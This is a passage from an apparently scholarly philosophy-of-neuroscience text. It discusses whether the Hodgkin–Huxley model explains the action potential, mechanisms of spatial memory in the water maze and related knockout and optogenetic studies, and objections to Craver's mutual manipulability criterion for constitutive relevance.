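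Craver relies on the first remark. He thinks the equations alone do not explain the action potential, because they don't show how the membrane changes its conductances. Hodgkin and Huxley chose *n⁴* because it fitted the delay in the potassium curves. They said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but wasn't worth the complication. They also suggested a physical reading, in which potassium can cross only where four particles have moved into place, and sodium only where three particles have moved in and a fourth isn't blocking the way. But they did not claim to have evidence for it. Craver compares the equations to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predict where the planets will appear but don't explain why they move.

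Craver also argues that an equation can't by itself distinguish causes from effects. The same formula relates a pendulum's length to its period whichever we take to be the cause. He also gives a practical reason for wanting the mechanism: people who know it can tell when the relations in a model will break down, and so can control the system better. He grants that the equations, together with what Hodgkin and Huxley already knew about membranes and ions, give a partial explanation, which he calls a *sketch*.

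Marcel Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, defends the model by Woodward's own criteria. The model contains *invariant* generalisations, which still hold when someone intervenes on their variables, and it is *modular*, so changing one of its relations leaves the rest intact. The experiments make this plausible, because the curves from clamped axons also worked for free ones, and experimenters could alter the sodium current without altering the potassium current. Weber also defends a version of *explanatory heteronomy*, the idea that explanations in biology get their force from the laws of physics and chemistry.

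Craver, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, replies that the model looks like an ideal case for that idea, since one can derive the impulse from physical laws and background conditions. If its creators were right to deny that it was an explanation, then derivation from laws is not enough, and Craver sides with them. But this depends on taking only the first of their two remarks as their verdict. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, calls that reading problematic and argues that the model is both causal and, in an important sense, explanatory.

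Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, accepts that the model explains little about how a channel works, but thinks this is a strength. On Levy's reading, the model explains how a great many gates opening and shutting produce a spike, and was never a serious attempt to explain what makes a single gate open. It requires only that the gates are separate, that each is open or shut, and that each responds to voltage independently of the others. A single gate behaves randomly, but the combined behavior of a large number of them is smooth and predictable. The shape of the protein makes no difference to this, so leaving it out is an abstraction rather than a gap.

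It is unclear whether Hodgkin and Huxley held such a view in 1952. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that their papers never mention ion channels, and Levy admits that they never set the view out. But they did have some evidence for it. They ruled out their earlier idea that a carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane, because the carriers would have produced an outward current first and they saw none. They also found that warming the axon makes the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changes its maximum, as if the gates opened sooner but their number stayed the same.

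Hodgkin and Huxley also inferred something about the gates from the steepness of the curves. At low conductances, a 4 mV change in voltage multiplied the sodium conductance by about 2.7. A gate controlled by a single electronic charge would need a change of about 25 mV to produce the same effect, so whatever moves must behave as though it had about six charges. They thought this conclusion was hard to avoid, whatever the details of the mechanism. Craver is right that they had no evidence for their three particles and a blocker, but the comparison with Ptolemy goes too far.

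The two remarks are consistent if they are about different phenomena. The conductance changes explain the impulse, and the equations for *n*, *m* and *h* only describe the conductance changes. Craver nearly says this when he calls those equations, at least, merely phenomenological. He would add that the explanation then relies on an unknown process. But Ylikoski's answer to the regress of parts applies here, because the conductances can explain the voltage before anyone has explained the conductances.

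### Testing Siegel and Craver's reply

The dispute is one case of a broader complaint, made by both James Woodward and Michael Rescorla, that mechanists must deny explanatory power to good explanations that mention no mechanism. Rescorla's examples include the ideal gas law and Bayesian models of perception, which predict what someone will see from the light reaching their eyes and their prior expectations.

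Siegel and Craver reply that this overlooks the difference between etiological and constitutive explanation, which have different standards. An etiological explanation must cite something that made a difference to the outcome. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the gas law helps explain why, because it relates the heating to the expansion. A constitutive explanation must reveal something about the mechanism, but the gas law only restates that gases expand when heated.

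Siegel and Craver therefore distinguish phenomenological laws from phenomenal models. A *phenomenological law* states a regularity without saying why it holds. Some of these laws relate events that don't cause each other, such as low tide and the high tide after it, and so explain neither event. Others, like the gas law, relate causes to effects and can serve in etiological explanations. A *phenomenal model* describes a system's inputs and outputs but nothing about the mechanism between them, so it can't be a constitutive explanation. A model that includes even some information about the mechanism is not phenomenal. Siegel and Craver don't require a model to include every detail, or hold that more detail is always better.

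Their paper doesn't discuss the Hodgkin–Huxley model, but we can ask how well the model answers three questions. The first is why the axon did not respond to a shock shortly after an impulse. The equations explain this well because they link the failure to the earlier impulse, through the inactivation and potassium conductance it left behind, and show that a later shock would have worked. This explanation is etiological, and it doesn't matter that Hodgkin and Huxley chose *n⁴* for convenience.

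Why the impulse has its shape is a constitutive question, and the model answers it too, since its terms correspond to real currents and to the membrane's real capacity to store charge. But the model doesn't explain why the sodium conductance rises and then falls at a steady voltage. Saying that *m* rises quickly and *h* falls slowly describes this pattern without identifying the mechanism behind it, just as the gas law describes how a gas behaves without identifying the mechanism.

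So the reply deals with Rescorla's kind of objection but doesn't settle the older dispute, because the model passes one constitutive test and fails another. Stuart Glennan suggests distinguishing the things to be explained instead of the kinds of explanation. His suggestion, which Siegel and Craver put in a footnote, works better here. Whether the model explains the action potential depends on whether the question is about the voltage or the conductances.

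### What later research on channels added

In the 1960s the idea of a channel was still controversial. The biophysicist Bertil Hille, whom Craver quotes, remembered prominent scientists at annual meetings asking anyone who used the word to first declare that it had no mechanistic implications. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, in 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann used the *patch clamp*, which can record the current through a single channel, to confirm that channels exist. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel, which let them see its structure.

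The patch-clamp results support Levy. Sigworth and Neher's 1980 recordings from single sodium channels showed currents that switched on and off in steps at random moments. Adding up several hundred of these records gave a smooth curve like the current through a whole membrane. Sigworth and Neher could do this without knowing what a channel looks like. Other researchers have kept the form of the 1952 equation for other neurons. For example, Connor and Stevens added a second potassium current in 1971 to model neurons in gastropods, the group that includes snails.

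The structural work answered Craver's question. A potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, but they don't travel from one side of the membrane to the other, as the particles Hodgkin and Huxley suggested would. The number of subunits matches the exponent in *n⁴*. Craver calls this match fortuitous, and he is probably right, since Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power over a fifth or sixth to keep the calculations manageable.

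Knowing the channels' structure also lets researchers explain effects that the equations can only represent. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops nerve impulses. Setting *gNa* to zero in the 1952 model represents this, and the calculated impulse disappears. But explaining why the poison blocks sodium and not potassium requires describing how its molecule fits into the mouth of the sodium channel's pore.

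## Spatial memory: components, learning and development

Unlike a nerve impulse, which leaves an axon almost exactly as it was, learning changes the brain, and the animal later uses the changed brain to remember. An event in an animal's brain can therefore be a component of what the animal is doing now and a cause of what it does later. A mouse learning its way around a pool of water, one of Craver's main examples in *Explaining the Brain*, shows this well.

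The pool is the Morris water maze. Morris (2008), the neuroscientist who devised it, traces the idea in *Morris water maze* to walking past the tanks of a marine laboratory every day. The maze is a round tank, usually 1.5 to 2 metres across, with a small platform just below the surface. Milk or something similar makes the water opaque, so the animal cannot see the platform. The water is cool enough that rats and mice want to get out, and over days of training they swim to the platform more and more directly. They start from different points at the edge, so they have to use things around the room to locate the platform. To test what an animal has learned, experimenters remove the platform and let it swim for 60 seconds. A rat that remembers the place goes there and swims back and forth over it before trying elsewhere.

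### Levels in the mechanism

Craver describes the mechanism at four levels. At the highest level, the mouse navigates the maze. At the next, its hippocampus forms a map of the space. Below that, synapses in the hippocampus, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, become stronger. At the lowest level, NMDA receptors, proteins in the membrane of the receiving neuron, open.

The map depends on *place cells*, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. The strengthening of synapses is *long-term potentiation* (LTP), a lasting increase in how strongly the receiving neuron responds to the same signal. According to *A Specific Role of Hippocampal NMDA Receptors and Arc Protein*, researchers usually produce LTP by electrical stimulation, though they have found some of its chemical traces in freely learning animals.

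An NMDA receptor is a channel that conducts only when the sending neuron has released glutamate and the receiving neuron is already less negative than it is at rest. At rest, a magnesium ion plugs the pore. So the receptor lets calcium in only when both neurons are active at about the same time. The calcium sets off a series of chemical reactions that strengthen the synapse. This is one way a brain can implement the rule Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together.

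Each item in Craver's list is on a lower level than the one above it because it is a component of that item. Things never get bigger as one goes down the levels, since a part can't be larger than its whole. But the red blood cells in the hippocampus, though small, are on a lower level in this mechanism only if they help form the map. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that blood flow increases while people perform a mental task, but that this alone does not make the blood part of the explanation. Things of very different sizes can also share a level. An axon between regions of the hippocampus may be millimetres long, and the bump on the receiving neuron where it ends about a thousandth of a millimetre, but both are components of the strengthening of a synapse.

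Levels in this sense are also local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they exist only relative to the phenomenon at the top. A hippocampal synapse cannot be ranked above or below a liver cell, because neither is a component of anything the other does.

### Damaging the hippocampus and blocking the receptor

In 1982, Morris, Paul Garrud, Nicholas Rawlins and John O'Keefe reported that destroying the hippocampus in rats made them much worse at finding the hidden platform, and that they did not recover. The rats could still swim to a platform they could see, so the damage had not simply made them blind, weak or indifferent to getting out of the water. Morris is cautious about this check, which most later studies have copied. It catches gross problems, but nobody is sure how sensitive it is, and some claim that even blind rats do surprisingly well in the maze until the experimenter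 removes the platform.

Rats with hippocampal damage can also learn where the platform is. After a very large number of trials over many days, they can do quite well even in the test without the platform. But they never succeed at a harder version, in which the platform moves to a new place each day. A normal rat takes about a minute to find it on the day's first trial and is much faster on the next, while a rat with no hippocampus doesn't speed up, however much training it has had. So the hippocampus appears to be a component of the mechanism for learning a new place quickly, and other parts of the brain can support a slower kind of learning.

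Morris's group next tested the NMDA receptor in an experiment published in 1986. While the rats trained, they continuously infused the fluid-filled spaces of the brain with AP5, a drug that blocks the receptor and so prevents LTP in the hippocampus but leaves ordinary signalling between neurons there intact. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press (2021) gives the details. The pool was 2.14 metres across and the platform 10 centimetres. After 15 training sessions, the experimenters removed the platform and recorded where each rat swam for 60 seconds. A rat swimming at random would average 15 seconds in each quarter of the pool. The 20 control rats spent about 35 seconds in the quarter where the platform had been, whereas the 10 rats on AP5 spent about the same time in all four.

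The treated rats did learn to tell a stable platform from one that tipped them back into the water when both were visible and painted differently, so AP5 had not stopped them from learning in general. The mirror-image form of the molecule had no effect on behaviour, which makes it unlikely that the infusion itself did the harm. The experimenters could produce LTP in the hippocampus of the control rats but not in the treated rats.

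These experiments change a part and record what the whole animal does. Experimenters can also do the reverse, having an animal learn something and recording from its parts. *The search for a hippocampal engram* describes a study in which rats learned to avoid a chamber where they had received a shock. The experimenters had placed eight electrodes in the CA1 region of each rat's hippocampus. Of the 44 electrodes in trained rats, 14 recorded a response at least 10 per cent above its earlier level. Most showed no such change, as one would expect if a single memory alters only a few of the synapses. According to the Oxford University Press summary, electrical stimulation after this training also produced less LTP than usual, as if learning had already used some of the capacity for it. Together, experiments in both directions provide the sort of evidence that Craver's mutual manipulability criterion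 requires.

### Learning one day and remembering the next

AP5 does not stop a rat from going to the platform if it has already learned where the platform is. According to *The 1980s*, a review of early work on NMDA receptors, Morris and colleagues showed this by varying when they gave the drug. They concluded that the brain needs these receptors to acquire a memory but not to store or retrieve it.

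A drug that blocks fast signalling between hippocampal neurons has a different effect. When experimenters gave it to trained rats, the rats still searched intently in one small area, as they had been trained to, but in the wrong part of the pool. Morris infers that they remembered how to search but did not know where. When given during training, the drug prevented rats from learning the place at all. This signalling therefore contributes to both learning and remembering the place, whereas the opening of NMDA receptors contributes only to learning it.

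The same event can be a component of one phenomenon and a cause of another. Suppose a mouse learns the platform's location on Monday and swims straight to it on Tuesday. If the phenomenon is Monday's learning, the opening of the receptors and the strengthening of the synapses are components of it and belong in a constitutive explanation. If the phenomenon is Tuesday's swim, those events are over before the swim starts, so they belong in an etiological explanation as structuring causes. The triggering cause is someone putting the mouse in the water. The *strengthened synapses*, however, are components of the swim, because they pass on signals as the mouse swims.

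A mouse that already knows the maze can navigate it with its NMDA receptors blocked. For that mouse, the receptor activity at the bottom of Craver's hierarchy is a past cause of its ability to navigate, not a component of its current navigation. Craver's top level, "navigating the maze", should therefore be read as learning to navigate it.

Training usually takes longer than a day, which slightly complicates the distinction between components and causes. The strengthening that happens on the third day of a two-week course is part of the course and also helps to cause the mouse's faster swim on the fourth. These roles are compatible. The rising phase of a nerve impulse is likewise part of the impulse and a cause of the fall that follows.

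Ylikoski would describe Monday differently, because for him constitutive explanations are about capacities and learning is a change in what the mouse can do. On his view, the strengthening of the synapses is part of a causal story about how the mouse came to know the place. A constitutive explanation of the mouse's ability to learn places would include its NMDA receptors, and one of its ability to find this platform would include its strengthened synapses. Craver and Ylikoski would therefore classify the strengthening differently, but they would hardly disagree about which parts matter for learning and which for recall.

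### Reactivating a memory with light

If particular cells are components of recall, activating them artificially might cause the behaviour that normally follows recall. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues tested this in 2012, using a fear memory rather than a maze. They engineered mice so that neurons in the dentate gyrus, another region of the hippocampus, would make a light-sensitive channel if they were active during a chosen period. During that period, the mice received shocks in a box. The experimenters then put them in a different box, where they had never been shocked, and shone light into the dentate gyrus. The mice froze, a sign of fear, but only while the light was on.

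To test whether activating any group of cells in the dentate gyrus would frighten a mouse, the experimenters labelled the cells that were active in a harmless box and then gave the mice shocks somewhere else. Activating the labelled cells with light did not make the mice freeze. The effect therefore depends on which cells the light activates and on what was happening to the mouse when they were last active together.

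In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues, in the same laboratory, studied the role of the cells separately from the strengthening of their synapses. Just after the shocks, they gave mice a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The labelled cells then lacked the stronger synapses that normally follow learning. The mice did not freeze when returned to the box, but they did freeze when light activated the labelled cells. Part of the memory had survived without the strengthening, and Ryan and colleagues suggest that it was the pattern of connections among the cells.

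This makes the account of Tuesday's swim more precise. Recall normally begins with sights and smells, and strengthened synapses seem to be components of recall that begins this way. When a laser triggers recall instead, the strengthened synapses may contribute nothing. The term "recall" covers both cases, so it is too broad, at least for deciding whether strengthened synapses are among the components of the phenomenon.

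### How development mixes the two kinds

A mouse has to grow a hippocampus before it can learn. Ylikoski thinks explanations of growth and development combine causal and constitutive explanation. His examples are how a fertilised egg becomes an adult organism, and how an infant's ability to perceive and think turns into the ability to speak a language.

Developmental explanations start and end with capacities, as constitutive explanations do. The infant has certain abilities and the adult has others, but the adult's abilities develop from the infant's over years, so the relation between them is causal. Developmental explanations also differ from most causal explanations because the system itself changes, gaining and losing parts and forming new connections between them. When we explain why a glass broke, by contrast, we take the glass for granted and ask what hit it. Ylikoski describes development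 as a chain of causes that reorganises the setting in which later causes act.

Many explanations of this sort cite an event, such as a shock or a shortage of something the young animal needs. Ylikoski is most interested in those that explain what an adult can do by what its parts, or their organisation, were like at the start of development. He calls these *hybrid* explanations.

Ylikoski uses them to separate two claims that are easily confused. The *distinctness thesis* is that causation and constitution are different relations, so causal explanations differ from constitutive ones. The *separateness thesis* is that every explanation is entirely causal or entirely constitutive. Ylikoski accepts distinctness but rejects separateness. The two blades of a pair of scissors are distinct and can be described separately, but an explanation of how the scissors cut will mention both.

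One might reply that a hybrid explanation can always be split into constitutive and causal steps. The egg has some capacity because of its parts (constitution), the egg grows into an adult (causation), and the adult has a capacity because of *its* parts (constitution). Ylikoski agrees that developmental dependence is not a third basic relation and can be analysed into the other two. So the separateness thesis might still be true of single steps, but it fails for the explanations that biologists actually give, which often connect an early part to an adult capacity and leave out the steps between.

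### What a knockout from conception can show

Gene knockouts are Ylikoski's main example of a hybrid. In a standard knockout, experimenters disable one gene in an embryonic stem cell and breed mice that lack the working gene in every cell. Disabling the gene changes a part of the stem cell, and so changes what the cell can do. But the experimenters want to explain the gene's effect on the adult mouse rather than the stem cell's capacities, so they compare adults that grew up with and without the working gene.

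In Ylikoski's general formula, the gene's working rather than not working explains why the adult has one set of capacities rather than another, given the same background. This doesn't explain the process between the gene and the adult's capacities. The background is also artificial, because the experimenter gives both groups the same cage and food. In the wild, a gene that made a mouse bolder might lead it to seek out different surroundings, which would affect how its brain developed. A comparison between identical cages would miss that part of the gene's influence.

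Suppose that adult mice without a certain gene cannot learn where the platform is. The gene's product might act in the adult hippocampus during learning, it might have helped to build the hippocampus months earlier and had no role since, or it might matter elsewhere, such as in the eyes. It is a component of adult memory only in the first case. The second case resembles the building of a stone arch, which builders hold up with a wooden frame until the last stone is in place and the frame can be removed. An arch built without the frame would collapse, which shows that the frame is part of the arch's causal history, but the frame does not help the finished arch to carry traffic because it is no longer there.

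A knockout that leaves memory intact is just as hard to interpret. Other genes may make up for the missing one as the animal grows, so the missing gene's product could still be a component of memory in every normal mouse.

The worry about development is justified for NMDA receptors. In young mice, the neurons that receive signals from the whiskers need these receptors to form a pattern that matches the whiskers on the snout. Mice that lack the receptor's essential subunit from conception die soon after birth, so researchers cannot test them in a maze as adults.

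### Removing the receptor from one region after birth

Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa (1996), in *The Essential Role of Hippocampal CA1 NMDA Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, restricted the knockout to the main neurons of CA1. In mice, they inserted a short DNA sequence on each side of a crucial stretch of the subunit's gene. The enzyme Cre cuts out whatever lies between two such sequences. They then crossed these mice with a strain in which Cre is active only in those CA1 neurons, producing mice that lose the gene there and keep it elsewhere.

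The mice also lose the receptor gene late. Using a marker gene, Tsien and colleagues found that the cutting happens in the third week after birth, about two weeks after CA1 has finished arranging its cells and connections. They had not yet timed the loss of the receptor gene directly, but thought it probably happened at the same time. The mice had normal whisker patterns, which is further evidence that the receptors were present when the brain needed them to develop.

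In slices of hippocampus, the team stimulated the axons leading into CA1 with a one-second burst of 100 pulses and measured the response 45 minutes later. They also trained 11 knockout mice and 37 control mice in the water maze for 12 days, with four trials a day. The three control groups were normal mice, mice with only the Cre gene, and mice with only the inserted DNA sequences.

| | CA1 knockouts | Range of the three control groups' averages |
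|---|---|---|
| Response in CA1 after the burst, compared with before | 100% | 157–178% |
| Time in the correct quarter, out of 60 seconds, after training | About 15 seconds (chance) | 21–27 seconds |
| Crossings of the platform's former place | 1.6 | 2.8–4.2 |

The knockout mice got faster at finding the platform during training, from about 50 seconds to about 28. They could have done this without knowing where it was, for example by learning how far it was from the wall and swimming around at that distance, so the test without the platform is more informative. In that test, they swam all over the pool. When the experimenters marked the platform's position with a black rectangle on the wall, the knockout mice started a little slower than the others but ended up just as good. A shorter burst of 40 pulses still produced LTP in their dentate gyrus.

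A companion study, *Impaired Hippocampal Representation of Space in CA1-Specific NMDAR1 Knockout Mice*, links the receptors to the map. The team recorded from CA1 neurons while the mice moved around. The neurons still fired in particular places, but the places were less sharply defined. Pairs of neurons whose places overlapped no longer fired in a coordinated way. With this study, the team had evidence at each of Craver's four levels from a single strain of mouse.

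The knockout avoids one weakness of the drug. AP5 spreads through the brain, and Tsien and colleagues point out that NMDA receptors in the outer cortex contribute to ordinary signalling as well as to changes in synapses. A rat on AP5 might therefore fail the task because its cortex is working badly. But experimenters can give the drug during learning or only during recall, whereas a knockout mouse lacks the receptors in CA1 from its third week onwards, and its CA1 may have adapted to the loss by the time it first sees the pool. Restricting a knockout by age and region rules out the receptor's roles in early brain development and in other regions, but it does not show that the receptor acts during learning. The drug is better suited to testing that.

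The loss of receptors was also less confined to one region than it first appeared. Tsien and colleagues made their electrical recordings in slices from mice three to seven weeks old, but later work on the same strain found that the loss spreads into the cortex as the mice get older. The objection to AP5 therefore applies again.

### Which kind of memory needs the receptor?

Other knockouts have made the NMDA receptor's role in the water maze less certain. *Impaired spatial working memory but spared spatial reference memory* reports that mice without working NMDA receptors in the dentate gyrus learned fixed locations as well as normal mice did. But they had trouble with *working memory*, which in these tasks means keeping track of information that changes from one trial to the next. The paper also discusses an earlier finding that rats already trained on a similar maze can learn a new platform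 location while on AP5, even though the drug completely blocks LTP at one set of synapses in the dentate gyrus.

In 2012, David Bannerman and colleagues tested mice that had no NMDA receptors in the dentate gyrus or the upper part of CA1. The mice learned the ordinary water maze as well as the controls, but did worse than them when two identical markers stood in the pool and only one had a platform under it. They tended to swim to a marker just because it was near, although other tests showed that they knew where the platform was. Bannerman and colleagues concluded that these receptors are not essential for forming long-term memories of places, but help an animal choose between conflicting memories.

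If that is right, Craver's hierarchy has the wrong phenomenon at the top. The receptors would still be components of how the mouse settles a conflict between two memories in the pool, but not of how it learns where the platform is. The evidence that the hippocampus itself is a component of learning a new place is much stronger, because destroying it prevents that learning, and so does silencing it, which is reversible.

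A 2025 study by Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues also raises doubts about the explanation at the level of synapses. They used electron microscopes to reconstruct the connections between CA1 and the neighbouring region CA3 in mice that had learned to associate a place with a shock. They found no strong preference for connections between CA3 and CA1 neurons that had both been active during learning, although Hebb's rule might lead one to expect it. Instead, the axons of the active CA3 neurons had more endings that each made contact with several neurons, whether or not those neurons had been active.

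The reconstructions show where the connections are but not how strong they are, so LTP may still have strengthened particular synapses. However, if learning also adds connections in this way, "synapses become stronger" describes only part of what happens at that level, and a constitutive explanation of recall must also include the new connections.

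## Testing whether a part is a component: mutual manipulability

The memory experiments ran in two directions, from part to whole and from whole to part. In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver combined the two into a general test he called *mutual manipulability*. It tests for *constitutive relevance*, the relation a part's activity must have to a phenomenon for the part to be a component of the phenomenon's mechanism. The experiments are routine in neuroscience, but critics have argued for more than a decade that Craver's description of them is incoherent.

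### Three experiments on a worm

A *C. elegans* worm has a gut, muscles, eggs and about three hundred neurons, and only some of these help it back away from a touch on the head. Suppose we suspect that ALML, one of its touch-sensitive neurons, is one of them. Craver and colleagues describe three experiments that would provide evidence about whether it is.

In an inhibitory experiment, the experimenter removes or silences ALML, touches the worm's head and sees whether the worm still backs up. If it doesn't, ALML may be a component, or the operation may have left the worm too sick to move.

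An excitatory experiment deals with that worry. The experimenter passes a current into the neuron ALML without touching the worm's head. If the worm backs up, activity in ALML can drive the behaviour. But passing a current into a neuron that plays no part in the response to a real touch might also make the worm back up.

So the experimenter also touches the head of an intact worm and records from ALML as the worm reverses. This experiment is *top-down* because it triggers the behavior of the whole worm and looks for a change in a part, while the other two are *bottom-up*. By itself, the recording would show only that ALML fires while the worm backs up, and the firing could be a by-product that doesn't contribute to the reversal. Each of the three experiments is weak evidence alone, but they have different weaknesses.

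### Craver's criterion

Craver writes *X* for the part and *φ* for its activity, and *S* for the whole and *ψ* for what the whole does. In the worm, *φ* could be how fast ALML fires and *ψ* how far the worm retreats. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

1. X is part of S.
2. In the circumstances that the explanation is about, some change to φ changes ψ.
3. In the same circumstances, some change to ψ changes φ.

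Craver spells out the last two with Woodward's ideal interventions:

*CR1: if an ideal intervention gives φ the value φ₁, then ψ has the value f(φ₁).*

*CR2: if an ideal intervention gives ψ the value ψ₁, then φ has the value g(ψ₁).*

Here *f* and *g* are whatever functions connect the two variables. The inhibitory and excitatory experiments test CR1, and the recording tests CR2.

The parthood condition excludes things like the hair that the experimenter uses to touch the worm, which affects the worm's behaviour but is not part of the worm. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, tightens this condition by requiring the part's *activity* to be part of the whole's behaviour, so the activity has to take place during that behaviour.

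Craver adds a separate condition for irrelevance. A part is irrelevant if one can't change the whole's behaviour by changing the part's activity and can't change the part's activity by changing the whole's behaviour. Irrelevance is harder to establish than relevance. One successful intervention in each direction shows that such interventions are possible, but Baumgartner and Gebharter point out in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that irrelevance requires showing that no such intervention is possible. For example, silencing ALML without effect doesn't establish that it is irrelevant, because stimulating it might still change the whole's behaviour.

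### Blood flow and heart rate

Starting a mental task increases blood flow in the brain, as CR2 requires. But in a passage that Baumgartner and Casini quote, Craver says that preventing the increase "will not prevent one from performing the task". The increase fails CR1, so he rules it out as a component. It is a *sterile effect*, which the mechanism produces but which contributes nothing to the phenomenon. This applies only to the increase, since cutting off the brain's blood supply would end the task.

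Heart rate has the opposite problem. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, discusses Craver's example of a memory task in which people read a list of words and later complete words from their opening letters. A drastic change in heart rate would affect their performance, so heart rate passes CR1. But completing words does not normally change heart rate, so heart rate fails CR2, and Craver treats it as a background condition.

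The heart-rate example depends on the task being calm. If people had to complete the words against the clock for money, their hearts would probably beat faster, and heart rate would seem to meet all three conditions. Craver could reply that the small rise during the task and the drastic change that disrupts the task are too different to count as the same activity. The original criterion doesn't make this explicit, although its 2021 replacement does.

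### Is the criterion only sufficient?

Let *B* mean that changing the part's activity changes the whole's behaviour, *T* that changing the whole's behaviour changes the part's activity, and *R* that the part's activity is constitutively relevant. (The letters stand for bottom-up, top-down and relevance.) Both sides agree that Craver holds this:

*If B and T, then R.*

They disagree about his condition for irrelevance. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), interpret it as follows:

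*If not (B and T), then not R.*

Together, these two formulas make passing both tests necessary as well as sufficient for being a component. Craver and colleagues reply that this misplaces the "not", and that Craver's condition was:

*If not B and not T, then not R.*

The formulas differ over parts that pass one test and fail the other:

| Tests passed | Example | Baumgartner and Casini's reading | Craver and colleagues' reading |
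|---|---|---|---|
| B and T | ALML, if all three experiments succeed | Component | Component |
| B only | Heart rate in word completion | Not a component | No verdict |
| T only | Increased blood flow in a mental task | Not a component | No verdict |
| Neither | Toenails in word completion | Not a component | Not a component |

Craver's wording supports the second reading, since his irrelevance condition joins the two failures with "and". He also repeatedly calls the criterion sufficient, and he describes components that don't satisfy it. But his use of the criterion supports his critics. He excludes both blood flow and heart rate, even though each fails only one test and so, on the second reading, the criterion doesn't settle whether either is a component.

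Baumgartner and Casini cite the blood-flow passage for this reason. They also argue that Craver needs the stronger reading, because he wants good explanations to include all and only the relevant components, and we can't use a merely sufficient condition to decide what to leave out. They add that even the weaker reading implies a necessary condition, which is that every component passes at least one of the tests.

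The stronger reading has a problem too, because it can exclude real components. ALML has a counterpart, ALMR, which also responds to touches on the head. If ALMR could produce the retreat alone, silencing ALML would make no difference, and an experimenter who relied on that result would wrongly exclude ALML. Stimulating ALML might still reveal its role, but not every component with a backup is so easy to stimulate. Craver therefore had good reason to make the irrelevance condition weak, but the weak version can't justify his claim about blood flow.

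### Why an intervention on the whole is never ideal

A more serious objection, which Baumgartner and Gebharter made in 2016, applies to both readings. They argued that CR2 requires something impossible, an ideal intervention on the whole with respect to the part. Such an intervention would have to change the whole's behaviour and affect the part's activity only through that behaviour.

Their argument relies on supervenience, applied to behaviour rather than capacities. A whole can't behave differently unless at least one of its parts does something different. For example, a worm that backs up instead of crawling forward must be contracting its muscles in a different pattern. The reverse doesn't hold, because many changes inside a worm make no difference to where it goes.

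The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that ALML's firing is a component of the worm's backing up. By CR2, some ideal intervention on the backing up changes ALML's firing.
2. This intervention causes a change in the worm's behaviour, so by supervenience some part must change too.
3. The part's change can't be an effect of the whole's change, or the reverse, because parts and wholes don't cause each other.
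4. The intervention must therefore affect the part by a separate route that doesn't go through the whole.
5. But an ideal intervention on the whole is not allowed to affect the part by a separate route.

Supervenience guarantees only that *some* part changes, so the change could be in a muscle and not in ALML. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that in this case the intervention may be ideal with respect to ALML, but it gives no evidence that ALML is a component. If ALML's firing does change, the intervention has reached ALML by a separate route and isn't ideal.

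They also go through the possible ways of arranging the causes. Suppose someone touches the worm's head, the worm backs up and ALML fires.

- **The touch causes the backing up, which causes ALML to fire.** This has the form of an ideal intervention on the whole, but it makes the whole cause its own part.
- **The touch causes ALML to fire, which causes the backing up.** Here the part causes its own whole. The touch also reaches ALML without going through the backing up, so it isn't an ideal intervention on the backing up.
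- **The touch causes both, by separate routes.** This involves no causation between part and whole. But the touch is now like the drop in air pressure that moves the barometer's needle and also brings the storm, so it isn't ideal either.

The touch makes ALML fire, and the firing leads to muscles contracting. But the contractions are only another part of the backing up, so this sequence doesn't show that the second arrangement is right.

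Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch makes certain cells release potassium, the pressure in the cells drops and their tissue collapses, which moves the leaf. In their view, touching the plant is a common cause of the movement and the potassium release, although it looks like an intervention on the movement that also changes the potassium. They think the same is true of anything else that makes the leaf move.

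Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it directly changes more than the variable it is aimed at. The usual remedy is a better experiment, such as one that moves the barometer's needle directly. Craver and colleagues accept that no better experiment would help here, because the neuron's firing is part of what the intervention is meant to change. They think overlap between the part and the whole is enough to create the problem, even without supervenience.

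If the criterion is both necessary and sufficient, nothing is a component of anything. If it is only sufficient, it never identifies a component, because no part ever meets the condition. Under Craver's weaker irrelevance condition, with *T* false for every part, any part that also failed *B* would count as irrelevant. The criterion could therefore still exclude the increased blood flow, although it could never identify a neuron as a component.

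### Romero's version

The same conflict appears if we assume that the interventions are possible. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Intel-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, finds an inconsistency between Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's criterion and the arguments against causation between levels. As Craver and colleagues set it out, the problem comes from four claims:

- ALML's firing is part of the worm's backing up.
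- CR2 requires an ideal intervention on the backing up that changes the firing.
- If an ideal intervention on one thing changes another, the first is a cause of the second.
- Parts and wholes do not cause each other.

If ALML satisfies CR2, then by Woodward's theory the backing up causes ALML to fire. But the firing is part of the backing up, so the last claim rules out this causation. Baumgartner and Gebharter use the premise that there is no part-whole causation to show that the interventions are impossible, whereas Romero's version assumes the interventions are possible and derives part-whole causation from them.

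The problem seems to affect CR1 too. By the same reasoning, if an ideal intervention on ALML changed the backing up, the neuron's firing would be a cause of the whole behaviour. Baumgartner and Gebharter direct their argument only at top-down interventions, because supervenience allows a part to change without the whole changing. But CR1 concerns cases where the whole does change, and these look just as troublesome if a part can't cause its whole.

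### Does a different kind of intervention help?

Woodward later amended the definition of an ideal intervention so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts on which the whole supervenes, even by a separate route. This makes top-down interventions possible. But under Woodward's theory, whatever responds to an ideal intervention on a thing is still an effect of that thing. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that a component would now be an effect of its whole under Woodward's theory but not under Craver's. Krickel presents the two results as a dilemma in which either constitutive relevance is a causal relation or the interventions it requires are impossible.

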